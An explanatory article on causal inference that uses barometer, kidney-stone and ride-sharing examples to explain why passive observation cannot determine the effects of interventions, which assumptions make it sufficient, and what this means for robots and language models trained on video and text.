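# Can Passive Observation Teach the Effects of Interventions?

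## What is the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen?

Causal inference is the study, in statistics, computer science and philosophy, of the effects of actions, such as giving a patient a drug or doubling a shop's prices. An experiment measures these effects directly, because somebody changes one thing and records what follows. But much of what people and machines learn from is records of events they did not cause, such as hospital records, weather logs and internet videos. Whether a learner can use such records to predict the effects of its own actions is an old problem in statistics, and it now matters to companies that train robots on video.

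### A barometer and a storm

Suppose a barometer in a harbour office reads low on 30% of days. Storms follow 80% of the low readings and 10% of the others, so they occur on 31% of all days (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31). A visitor who sees a low reading should raise their forecast of a storm from 31% to 80%. Now suppose the visitor opens the case and pushes the needle down, on a day picked without regard to the weather. The barometer again reads low, but the forecast should stay at 31%.

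Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, but the needle doesn't affect the weather. Seeing a low reading is evidence of low pressure only as long as pressure moves the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to separate real causes from spurious ones, because the correlation between the reading and storms disappears once somebody sets the dial independently of the pressure.

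The usual notation distinguishes the two forecasts. If N stands for the needle and S for a storm, the probability of a storm given that somebody *sees* a low needle is P(S | N = low) = 0.80, and the probability given that somebody *sets* the needle low is P(S | do(N = low)) = 0.31. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that Robins had expressed the same idea in 1986 with different symbols.

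Even when seeing one value makes another certain, setting the first may have no effect on the second. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dice of which an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. If somebody instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

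An *intervention*, then, sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Touching the needle is not enough. Imagine an experimenter who checks the air pressure each morning and pushes the needle down only when the pressure is low. She acts freely, yet storms will follow 80% of her pushes, because her own choices now carry the information that the needle used to carry. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock rule out such cases with four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. For an intervention on X to test whether X affects Y:

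- the intervention alone must determine X;
- it must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- it must not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route;
- it must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

The experimenter who checks the pressure breaks the third condition. A doctor breaks the second condition if the drug in a pill does nothing and patients recover because they believe in the pill.

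### Equations, arrows and hidden causes

Researchers make these ideas exact with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that states how each variable arises from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by four ingredients: the background variables, the variables inside the model, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background. In its simplest form the barometer needs three equations:

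- pressure = background weather (low on 30% of days)
- needle = pressure
- storm = a function of pressure and other background factors

We intervene on the needle by replacing the second equation with "needle = low" and leaving the others unchanged. The storm equation does not include the needle, so storms still occur on 31% of days. When we only see a low needle, we keep all the original equations and consider just the days on which they produced that reading.

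A *causal graph* is a drawing of the same model, with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. It shows which variables depend on which, but not how much. An intervention erases the arrows into the variable that somebody sets, and it affects only that variable and the ones it causes, directly or indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill on which the knob sets the gas level, the gas and igniter together produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If somebody sets the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high.

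All this assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others intact, a property researchers call autonomy or modularity. Wang and colleagues warn that real systems do not always have this property. A patient who receives a treatment may change other habits because of it, which changes the equation for recovery as well as the equation for treatment.

Air pressure in the barometer example is a *confounder*, a common cause of an action and its apparent result. A confounder makes the two occur together even if the action has no effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated and educated people may be more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Anyone who simply compared participants with everyone else would then mistake the effects of motivation and education for effects of the programme.

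Confounding can even reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. 95% of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

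| | Takes the drug | Does not take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the records (seeing) | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if an official decides for everyone (doing) | 25% | 40% |

The drug appears to save lives in the records because the doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to live anyway. Resistant patients make up 74% of those who took it but only 25% of the population. If an official trusted the top row and prescribed the drug to everyone, survival would be 25%, compared with 40% if no one took it.

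A randomised trial removes the problem by intervening. Education and health insurance ordinarily influence who takes a drug for high blood pressure, but in a trial the experimenter assigns the drug by coin toss, so these factors no longer affect the choice. In the model, the experimenter has replaced the equation for treatment with a source of chance unconnected to anything else in the system.

Without a trial, the effect may still be *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a doctor who gives one of two treatments preferentially to sicker patients. If analysts know, or can reasonably assume, how the doctor chose, and have data on the patient characteristics that guided the choice, they can compare the treatments meaningfully. If either is missing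 and no other assumption makes up for it, the effect is not identifiable, and collecting more records of the same kind does not change that.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* labels association, intervention and counterfactual. Association is about what seeing one thing implies about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what happens if somebody changes something, such as doubling the price of the toothpaste. Past sales alone are not enough to predict the result, since customers may behave differently at the new price. Counterfactual questions are about how a case with a known outcome would have gone if something had been different. Wang and colleagues show how this differs from intervention with a bet that pays $10,000 for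 calling a coin toss correctly. Calling heads instead of tails has no effect on expected winnings, but somebody who called heads and lost would have won $10,000 by calling tails. Knowledge at a higher level is enough to answer questions at the levels below it, but the reverse is generally not true, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that it fails for almost every structural causal model. A learner that starts from associations therefore has to reach the level of intervention to predict the effects of its own actions.

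### Who acted, and who only watched

The three levels can look like a ranking of learners. Bareinboim and colleagues pair "seeing" with supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model fits data it receives, and "doing" with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. A reader could easily conclude that a model that never acts in training can learn only associations.

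Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, object that this runs two distinctions together. A learner is *passive* if it does not choose the actions in its training data, and *active* if it does. Data are *interventional* if somebody, not necessarily the learner, set the variable of interest from outside. They are *observational* if the variable took its value in the ordinary way, with nobody setting it independently of its usual causes. In their words, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results in a scientific paper do not turn into observational data because somebody reads the paper instead of writing it. All four combinations occur:

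| | Observational data | Interventional data |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learner | A forecaster studies ten years of needle readings and storms | A student reads the report of a randomised drug trial |
| Active learner | An experimenter checks the pressure, sets the needle to match it and logs the storms | An experimenter sets the needle by coin toss and logs the storms |

The experimenter who moves the needle by hand, but always to match the pressure, learns no more than the forecaster. After a year, her log contains the same 80% that the forecaster found in the archive. A doctor who always gives the stronger drug to sicker patients, and who learns only from how those patients fare, is in much the same position. The student has never treated anyone but still learns what the drug does, because someone else assigned the treatments by coin toss.

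The student does need to know that a coin decided who got which treatment. A trial report would include this, but a bare table of treatments and recoveries would not, and the same numbers could have come from a trial or from a ward where other factors affected both treatment and recovery. So a passive learner may not be able to recognise an intervention even when the record contains one.

This is consistent with Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks kinds of information. A trial report contains information about interventions, the hierarchy's second level, whoever reads it. Lampinen and colleagues reject the inference that a passively trained system is limited to association. Text on the internet includes many experiments, and many accounts of people finding a fault in a program by changing one line at a time. The researchers also found that agents trained only on records of experiments could run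 new ones. They still expect models that also train actively to learn more robust causal strategies.

Video is harder to place in the table. A weather camera yields observational data, and a film of a laboratory experiment may yield interventional data, but most footage of people falls somewhere in between. For example, a cook who turns down the gas sets the knob by hand, but does so because the pan has begun to smoke.

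### Why robot makers care

Robotics companies are betting on this sort of footage because recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive, while people upload enormous amounts of everyday video. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) presents a *world-action model*, a robot policy built on a model that predicts video, as part of a "bet that the best policy models will learn from video". The company compares this with the way language models learned from text. Embo (2026), a start-up that announced $110 million in seed funding in November, plans to pretrain a "robot brain" on internet video, reasoning that predicting video teaches a model about objects, physical interactions and the course of a task. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) uses video with no record of anyone's actions to pretrain even the part of the model that will later choose the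 robot's movements.

Predicting what comes next in a video is, on its face, a question of association. A model that had watched years of footage from the harbour office would learn, correctly, to expect a storm when the needle was low. But a robot that had just pushed the needle down would be wrong to expect one. Both Embo and the pretraining method use more than video to correct this error. Embo will fine-tune its model on the experience of its own humanoid robots and then apply reinforcement learning. The pretraining method adds a second stage of training on demonstrations that include a record of the actions.

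## Why can observation alone not settle what an intervention would do?

In general, no model can work out from the harbour office's records alone that the barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather, however clever the model is or however much footage it has. Two toy machines are enough to prove this.

### Two machines with the same records

Each machine has two lamps, X and Y. Once a minute, each lamp either comes on (1) or stays off (0).

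- In the *copying machine*, a fair coin decides X, and a wire from X makes Y do the same.
- In the *hidden-coin machine*, a fair coin inside the case decides both lamps, and no wire runs between them.

Anyone watching either machine sees both lamps on half the time and both off the other half. If somebody switches on lamp X by hand, Y always comes on in the copying machine, but in the hidden-coin machine Y still follows the coin, so it comes on half the time.

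| | Copying machine | Hidden-coin machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both lamps off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only one lamp on | 0 | 0 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 1 | 1/2 |

Watching for longer does not help. Both machines produce any given n-minute record of matching lamps with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so an observer who starts out thinking the two machines equally likely will still think so after a million minutes. If she must give a single probability that Y will come on when she switches on X, the safest answer is 3/4, which is wrong by 1/4 for either machine. Any other answer is wrong by more for one of them.

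Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a similar result for a broad class of systems. If two models both fit the records but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, any learner that only observes will, in the worst case, be wrong on average about at least half of that share. In their setting, the models disagree about situations that never occur in the records, so more records of the same kind don't lower this minimum error.

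The researchers also demonstrated the problem by training image networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour went with digit size. The networks made no errors on pictures held back for testing. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits. Labels based purely on colour disagreed with the shape-based labels equally often. The test pictures could not reveal this problem because colour and size went together in them too.

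It may look as though the trouble with the lamps is that they match perfectly, so that an observer never sees one on without the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which every combination occurs equally often and the records still mislead. Imagine four hidden types of patient, each a quarter of the population:

| Hidden type | Takes the treatment by choice? | Recovers in the records? | Would recover if made to take it? |
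|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of those who take the treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't, so an analyst would see no correlation. If everyone took it, however, 75% would recover, because it cures type B patients, who need it but never take it. The same records would also fit a treatment that has no effect on anyone, so the analyst might mistakenly call this one useless.

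### Does it help to know what came first?

Video shows the order of events, which many tables of data do not, and this rules out some possibilities. For example, if X always lights up a second before Y, Y cannot be switching on X. But the hidden coin could also light X first and Y a second later, so both machines remain possible.

The same thing happens on film. A camera at a railway level crossing records the barrier coming down and, a minute later, a train going past. The order never varies, but lowering the barrier would not make a train come. The approaching train triggers the barrier while still out of shot. Videos often show the effects of causes that lie outside the frame or happened before the recording began.

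Order is much more useful when combined with other assumptions. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing methods can recover a unique causal model from ordered sequences of words if the sequences also meet standard causal assumptions.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The lamps are one case in which observation fails. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which covers structural causal models in general. The theorem uses the idea of one level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapsing* to another.

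Different models with the same observed variables can produce the same records. If every model that produced the same records as the true model also predicted the same result for every intervention, the level of intervention would collapse to the level of association. A learner could then fit any model that matched the records and read the effects of actions from it. Similarly, the counterfactual level collapses to the level of intervention if every model that matches the true model on all experiments also matches it on all counterfactuals. According to the theorem, almost no structural causal model has either kind of collapse.

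"Almost no" here means a set with zero volume. The proof represents each group of models that agree on all counterfactual questions as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The points where any collapse occurs have zero volume in that space, just as a line has zero area in a square. A model picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution, would therefore have zero chance of a collapse.

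All the exceptions concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Experiments on the copying machine, for example, would show that Y always equals X, which settles what Y would have been on a past occasion if X had been different. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions. Whatever the true model is, some other model produces the same records but gives a different result for at least one intervention.

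The proof constructs that other model and has two cases. In the first, some variable in the true system affects another. The rival model uses a deck of cards, each listing a value for every observed variable, with each combination of values in the same proportion as in the records. A hidden draw picks one card, and every variable takes its value from that card. The hidden-coin machine is an example with two cards. The rival model produces the same records, but no variable affects any other, so changing one leaves the rest as they were.

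Similarly, if an editor paints a ball out of frame 100 of a film, the ball is still there in frame 101, because the earlier frame did not cause the later one. From the footage alone, a viewer can't rule out that the world it shows is also one where earlier moments don't cause later ones.

In the other case, no variable in the true system affects any other. The rival model must then include an effect that does not show up in the records, like that of the treatment that helps only people who never take it. The deck of cards would not work as the rival model, because it would predict the result of every intervention correctly.

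The rest of the proof deals with counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a simple example, restated here as a drug trial. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with the drug and 50% without it. The drug may do nothing to anybody, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Even an unlimited number of trials would give the same averages in both cases, so we could not learn from them whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The general proof changes the true model slightly in a similar way, so that the change cancels out in every experiment.

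*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar pair of models for sequential decisions, where each action affects the situation in which the next one is taken. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information observation leaves out. In one family of models with n variables, a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but answering every interventional question takes a number of bits that grows in proportion to n². This gap remains even if the observer has infinite data.

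### No causes in, no causes out

To draw a causal conclusion from records, an analyst has to make some causal assumption. Philosophers and statisticians knew this long before anyone proved the theorem. Researchers often summarize it as "no causes in, no causes out", a phrase they credit to Nancy Cartwright's 1989 work.

Ibeling and Icard show why the records cannot confirm that assumption. An observer of the lamps might assume that X and Y have no common cause. Given that assumption and the order of events, the records determine the effect of X on Y. But the hidden-coin machine violates the assumption and produces exactly the same records, so no amount of watching could confirm it. The same problem arises for any assumption strong enough to settle the effects of all interventions, because every possible set of records fits models that predict different results for some intervention.

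"A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference" proves a version of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem that uses topology, the mathematics of closeness and continuity, instead of volume. The paper calls a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests keeps the chance of accepting it below a fixed limit when it is false, however much data there is, and makes that chance approach certainty as the data grow when it is true. The cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set, which is too thin to contain any verifiable hypothesis. A scientist who could run every conceivable experiment as often as she liked therefore still could not verify that she was in one of these cases, even if she knew the order in time of all the variables.

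### How far observation can narrow an effect

Records still rule out some answers. Suppose we want to know how many people would recover if everyone took a certain action. For those who took it anyway, the records already contain the answer. For the others we know nothing, so the share who would recover could be anywhere from none to all. In symbols, with x for taking the action, x′ for not taking it and y for recovering:

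P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + P(x′)

For the lamps, this puts the chance that Y comes on when somebody switches on X between 1/2 and 1. The chance is 1/2 for the hidden-coin machine and 1 for the copying machine, so the range cannot be narrower without further assumptions.

The invented drug from the previous section, which seemed to save lives because doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients, shows how wide the range can be. Out of every 1,000 patients, 290 take the drug, and 215 of these survive. The other 710 do not take it, and 227 of these survive. If an official gave the drug to everyone, anywhere from 215 to 925 would survive. The true figure is 250. If the official banned it, the same reasoning gives a range from 227 to 517, and the true figure is 400. Judging from the records alone, the drug could therefore lower survival by as much as 30 percentage points or raise it by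 as much as 70.

For any action that people either take or don't, and any outcome that either happens or doesn't, the average effect could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points before we see any data. Observation alone always cuts that range in half, to exactly 100 points. The remaining range always includes zero, so observation alone can never establish that the action has any average effect.

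The range for an action is more useful when almost everybody takes that action, because the range is as wide as the share of people who don't. If 95% of drivers brake at a bend, records of the bend narrow the accident rate if everyone braked to a range of five percentage points. The same records barely narrow the rate if nobody braked, because that range is 95 points wide.

Even wide bounds can show that a model is wrong. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, derives bounds on the outcomes of sequences of decisions that hold whatever the hidden confounders are. He uses them to test "digital twins", computer simulations of real systems such as a patient's body. A twin is wrong if its prediction for a treatment falls outside the bounds, but a prediction inside them may still be wrong.

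### What a good guesser can do

A learner who only watches can still be right about interventions. The theorem from Bareinboim and colleagues concerns what the data determine without added assumptions. They warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field studies the assumptions under which observation is sufficient.

Suppose an observer has good reason to think that 90% of machines with matching lamps have a wire between them. She will put the chance that Y comes on when she switches on X at 95% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5). If she is right about machines in general, this is a good forecast. She learned from watching this machine that its lamps match, but her 90% estimate that they are wired together came entirely from what she believed beforehand.

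Ibeling and Icard compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no method can learn from data without assumptions about where the data came from. Machine learning works anyway, because many methods have assumptions that suit the data people give them. A video model's assumptions might likewise lead it to explanations that are true of kitchens and workshops. Their theorem shows that, in some possible worlds, such a model would be wrong about some interventions, but only tests can show how often it is wrong in ours.

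### Pearl's claim about learning machines

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) wrote that passive observation cannot reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data", so machine learning systems based only on associations cannot reason about new actions. He added that a more sophisticated training objective would not help, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association.

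His argument has a mathematical premise and a factual one. The mathematical premise is that observational data do not determine the effects of interventions, and the factual premise is that these systems learn only from observational data. Critics can accept the first and deny the second. Butkus (2025) does this using the same distinction between passive and observational data as Lampinen and colleagues, and gives language models' training text as an example.

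Pearl's remark about training objectives has the same weakness. A system trained on the results of a large randomised trial to predict recovery only optimises a property of the observed data, yet the pattern it finds is the effect of the treatment. Whether a learned pattern is a causal effect depends on how the data were produced, whatever the training objective.

Pearl has since changed his mind about text. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI systems were still stuck on the lowest level, as the two had written in *The Book of Why* (2018). Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill. He asked whether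 the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner.

A language model can answer questions about interventions correctly even if it has learned only associations, because those associations are between words. People rarely write that lowering a level-crossing barrier by hand made a train arrive, so a model that predicts the next words well will tend to say correctly that lowering the barrier doesn't bring a train. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević conjectures that language models succeed at causal questions only by reciting causal facts that people have already stated in the training text.

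Pearl held a similar view in 2023. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that it would need new prompting for a problem with the same structure about, say, inoculations. He was judging only ChatGPT as it was then. The hierarchy does not settle whether a language model can apply a causal structure to a new problem, so experiments are needed to find out.

Pearl does not think acting is enough by itself either. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has tried two moves many times can learn which wins more often. But in his view, unless it also has a causal model, it cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the effect of combining two actions it has only tried separately.

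Pearl still holds that the limits apply to raw data. In an interview with Harris in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he said that language models summarise "world models" that people have already written down. For example, they learn about medical treatments from doctors' interpretations of hospital data. He argued that models given only the data could not get from correlation to causation, even at greater scale.

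Pearl's concession about text also covers some video. When a mechanic explains a repair on camera, her words contain causal claims, just as a manual does. Silent footage of the repair contains no such claims, but it does show somebody acting for a reason and seeing the result, as does footage of the cook who turns down the gas. A contributor to the online discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that records in which an agent has some information, makes a decision, acts on it and gets an outcome also carry information about causes. If so, how much a viewer can learn from the silent footage depends on why the mechanic acted as she did and how much of her reason the camera recorded.

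## Which assumptions make observation sufficient?

Between 1972 and 1985, doctors in a group of London hospitals removed kidney stones by open surgery or by a keyhole operation. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) reported in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* that open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and the keyhole operation in 289 of 350 (83%). The doctors had not assigned treatments at random. A hospital that chose by these percentages would pick the operation that was less likely to succeed, but accounting for stone size, which was also recorded, is enough to correct the mistake.

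### Adjusting for what guided the choice

That information is the size of the stone. *Confounding*, a post on the website of the computer scientist Léon Bottou, gives the full figures:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

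Open surgery did better with small stones and with large ones. It looks worse overall because doctors used it for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Stone size is a confounder, and *back-door adjustment* removes its influence. We take each treatment's success rate at each size, then average these rates using the mix of sizes among all patients, whichever treatment they had:

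P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size)

As *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) notes, 357 of the 700 patients had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The formula gives:

- open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 83.3%
- keyhole operation: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 77.9%

The name comes from back-door paths in causal graphs. These paths link the treatment to the outcome but begin with an arrow *into* the treatment, like the path from treatment back to stone size and on to success. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) proved that the formula is correct if the variables we adjust for block every back-door path and are not effects of the treatment.

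You can't tell from the numbers alone whether these conditions hold. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) considers what would change if the table's two columns separated patients by whether they had an infection after the operation, instead of by stone size. If the operation affects the risk of infection, and infection affects recovery, then adjusting for infection hides part of the operation's effect. The unadjusted comparison would then be the right one, and the keyhole operation would be better, even with the same numbers in the table.

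Adjustment also fails if nobody recorded an important confounder. Bottou's post suggests one possibility, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could affect both the choice of operation and its success. Adjusting for it might reverse the conclusion a second time.

Even with the right variables, the data must satisfy *positivity*, the condition that every action of interest was sometimes taken in every relevant situation. If the doctors had used open surgery for every large stone, we would not know how well keyhole operations would work on large stones, and their success rate across all patients could be anywhere from 44% to 93%.

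Adjustment also relies on modularity, the assumption that a new rule for choosing operations would not change the success rate for a given operation and stone size. The rate might change if, for example, surgeons who had done few open operations suddenly had to do hundreds. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes this assumption as stability across "regimes", such as ordinary practice and deliberate intervention.

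### Following an effect through a middle step

Sometimes nobody recorded the confounder, but the records include a step through which the action has its effect. Pearl's example is smoking. Suppose an unrecorded gene makes people crave nicotine and also causes lung cancer, so that we cannot adjust for it. We may still be able to work out the effect of smoking if we know how much tar each person has in their lungs. This is the *front-door* method, and it requires that:

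- smoking causes cancer only through tar;
- smoking and tar have no unrecorded common cause;
- tar and cancer have no unrecorded common cause, apart from any whose influence on tar passes through smoking.

The effect of smoking on tar can then be read straight from the records. To find the effect of tar on cancer, we use back-door adjustment, with smoking as the variable to adjust for. Combining the two gives

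P(cancer | do(smoking = x)) = Σ P(tar | x) × [Σ P(cancer | tar, x′) × P(x′)]

where the outer sum runs over amounts of tar and the inner one over smokers and non-smokers.

The smoking example probably doesn't meet its own conditions. Critics point out that smoking may cause cancer other than through tar, and that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar in the lungs and cancer. *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) presents a more convincing case, using records of 95.6 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides but only 8.7% of rides they had agreed to share for a lower fare. Drivers commonly believed that sharing led to lower tips, but thrifty people may be both more likely to share and less likely to tip.

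The middle step is whether the app found a second passenger, which it did on 70% of the rides where the first had agreed to share. This depends largely on who else nearby is going the same way, and much less on the first passenger's character. Passengers who had agreed to share tipped on 8.6% of rides when the app found a second passenger and 9.2% when it did not. A second passenger therefore lowered the chance of a tip by 0.6 percentage points. Because the app found one 70% of the time, agreeing to share lowered the chance by about 0.4 points, compared with the original gap of 11.7 points. This rough calculation leaves out the study's controls for fare, time and place, but the study included them and also found that nearly all of the gap came from the kind of person who agrees to share.

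Such cases are rare. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the front-door method as almost absent from the social sciences, though *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) reports renewed interest and a few recent uses in epidemiology. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) extends the method to cases where the middle step has its own hidden confounder.

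### When the diagram gives no answer

Back-door and front-door adjustment can both be derived from a more general method, Pearl's *do-calculus*, which has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(...). The rules specify when we may ignore an observation, replace an action with an observation, or ignore an action. If we can use them to remove every "do", we can calculate the resulting formula from records.

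In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to find every such formula. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, proved that they are. This makes the do-calculus *complete*, meaning that if it cannot derive an effect from a causal diagram and observational data, no other method can without further assumptions. Their algorithm either produces a formula or finds a pattern in the diagram that proves no formula exists. But somebody must supply the diagram, and if it is wrong, the algorithm's result may be wrong too.

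In the simplest hopeless diagram, X affects Y and the two also have a hidden common cause. To make progress here, researchers often look for an *instrumental variable*, something that changes X but has no other connection with Y. Suppose a clinic tosses a coin to decide which patients to offer a drug. Of those who get the offer, 60% take the drug and 55% recover. Of the others, 10% obtain the drug elsewhere and 45% recover. The offer raised drug use by 50 points and recovery by 10. If it affects recovery only through the drug, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 10/50, or 20 points. In general, with Z as the instrument,

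effect of X on Y = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together.

Pearl pointed out that the instrument alone is not enough. The division gives the average effect if the drug helps everyone equally. If the effect varies between patients, but the offer discourages no one from taking the drug, the result applies only to patients who took the drug because of the offer. Without an assumption like these, an instrument generally gives only a range of possible effects.

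Instruments are especially unreliable when they barely affect X. Suppose an offer raised drug use by only 2 percentage points, but also raised recovery by 1 point by reassuring patients. The formula would then estimate a 50-point effect for a useless drug.

This sort of error seems to be common. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) re-ran 70 analyses from 67 articles in three leading journals for *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* Researchers usually use instruments because they suspect that ordinary regression exaggerates an effect. Yet the instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 68 of the 70 analyses, and at least five times larger in 24. The gap was greatest where instruments were weak, but this pattern almost disappeared among experimental instruments. Differences in how people respond could explain some of the gap, but Lal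 and colleagues mainly attribute it to weak instruments that also affected the outcome by another route or shared hidden causes with it. The same worry would apply to video if a researcher used the identity of the person performing an action as the instrument.

### Clues in the noise

The methods so far require someone to specify which variables affect which. Other methods try to infer the direction of an effect from the data by restricting the form of the equations. The best known is LiNGAM, short for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own random noise, and that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes. The noise terms must be independent, and at most one may follow a bell curve.

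For example, let X be the roll of one die, and let Y be X plus the roll of a second die. If we treat X as the cause and subtract it from Y, the remainder is the second roll, which is independent of X. If we instead treat Y as the cause, the best straight-line prediction of X is half of Y, and the remainder is half the difference between the two dice. This remainder depends on Y: when Y is 2, both dice show a one and the remainder is 0, but when Y is 7, it can be anything from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 1. The model therefore fits only if X is the cause.

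If both quantities followed bell curves instead, the remainder would be independent in either direction, so both directions would fit the records equally well. Later methods also allow curved relationships, as long as the noise is additive.

The assumption that X and Y have no hidden common cause matters most. Suppose the X we recorded was a display showing the number on a hidden die, and the machine added that number to the second roll to make Y. The records would be identical and LiNGAM would again identify X as the cause, but changing the display would do nothing to Y. This limitation is serious for video, where hidden common causes are a bigger problem than the direction of an effect.

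### Relationships that hold everywhere

Another approach uses records from several environments. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, uses the stability that Dawid describes as a test. An outcome's relationship to its full set of direct causes should be the same in every environment, provided the environments differ only in other parts of the system. Its relationship to a symptom may change between environments.

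Suppose a second harbour has a broken barometer that reads low on a random half of days. Storms follow 80% of low readings in the first harbour but only 31% in the second. Storms follow 80% of days with low air pressure in both harbours, so only air pressure passes the test.

The method checks every combination of recorded variables in this way and identifies as causes only the variables that appear in every passing combination. If the environments are too similar, many combinations pass and the method may identify no causes.

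The test can also identify the wrong cause if an important variable is missing. Suppose nobody recorded the pressure, both barometers work, and the second harbour has low pressure on 60% of days instead of 30%. Storms occur there on 52% of days, compared with 31% in the first harbour, but in both harbours they still follow 80% of low readings and 10% of the others. The difference in readings fully accounts for the difference in storms, so the test would wrongly identify the needle as a cause.

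Internet video comes from a huge variety of homes, streets and workshops, which may expose many false patterns, but not those that hold in every setting.

### When recorded states and actions are enough

The case closest to video is a long record of states, actions and the states that followed. The state here means everything recorded about the scene at a given moment. Suppose that:

- the state includes every common cause of the action and the next state;
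- the records include the actions;
- positivity holds, so every action of interest sometimes occurs in every relevant state.

Then seeing an action and doing it have the same result:

P(next state | state, do(action)) = P(next state | state, action)

This is back-door adjustment with the state in place of stone size. Among moments with exactly the same state, whatever led a person to choose one action over another affects what happens next only through that action, so the choice can be treated as random. A model could therefore learn the effects of actions without acting, even if its data included no randomised trials. It could also predict the result of a plan one step at a time, if the conditions hold at every step and the state includes everything from the past that still matters.

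The same recorded state can be sufficient for one prediction but not for another. In chess, the position on the board and the player's move completely determine the next position, whatever the player was thinking. But who wins also depends on the players' skill. Strong players choose different moves from weak ones and also win more often, so a model trained only on positions and moves would attribute some of the effect of skill to the moves.

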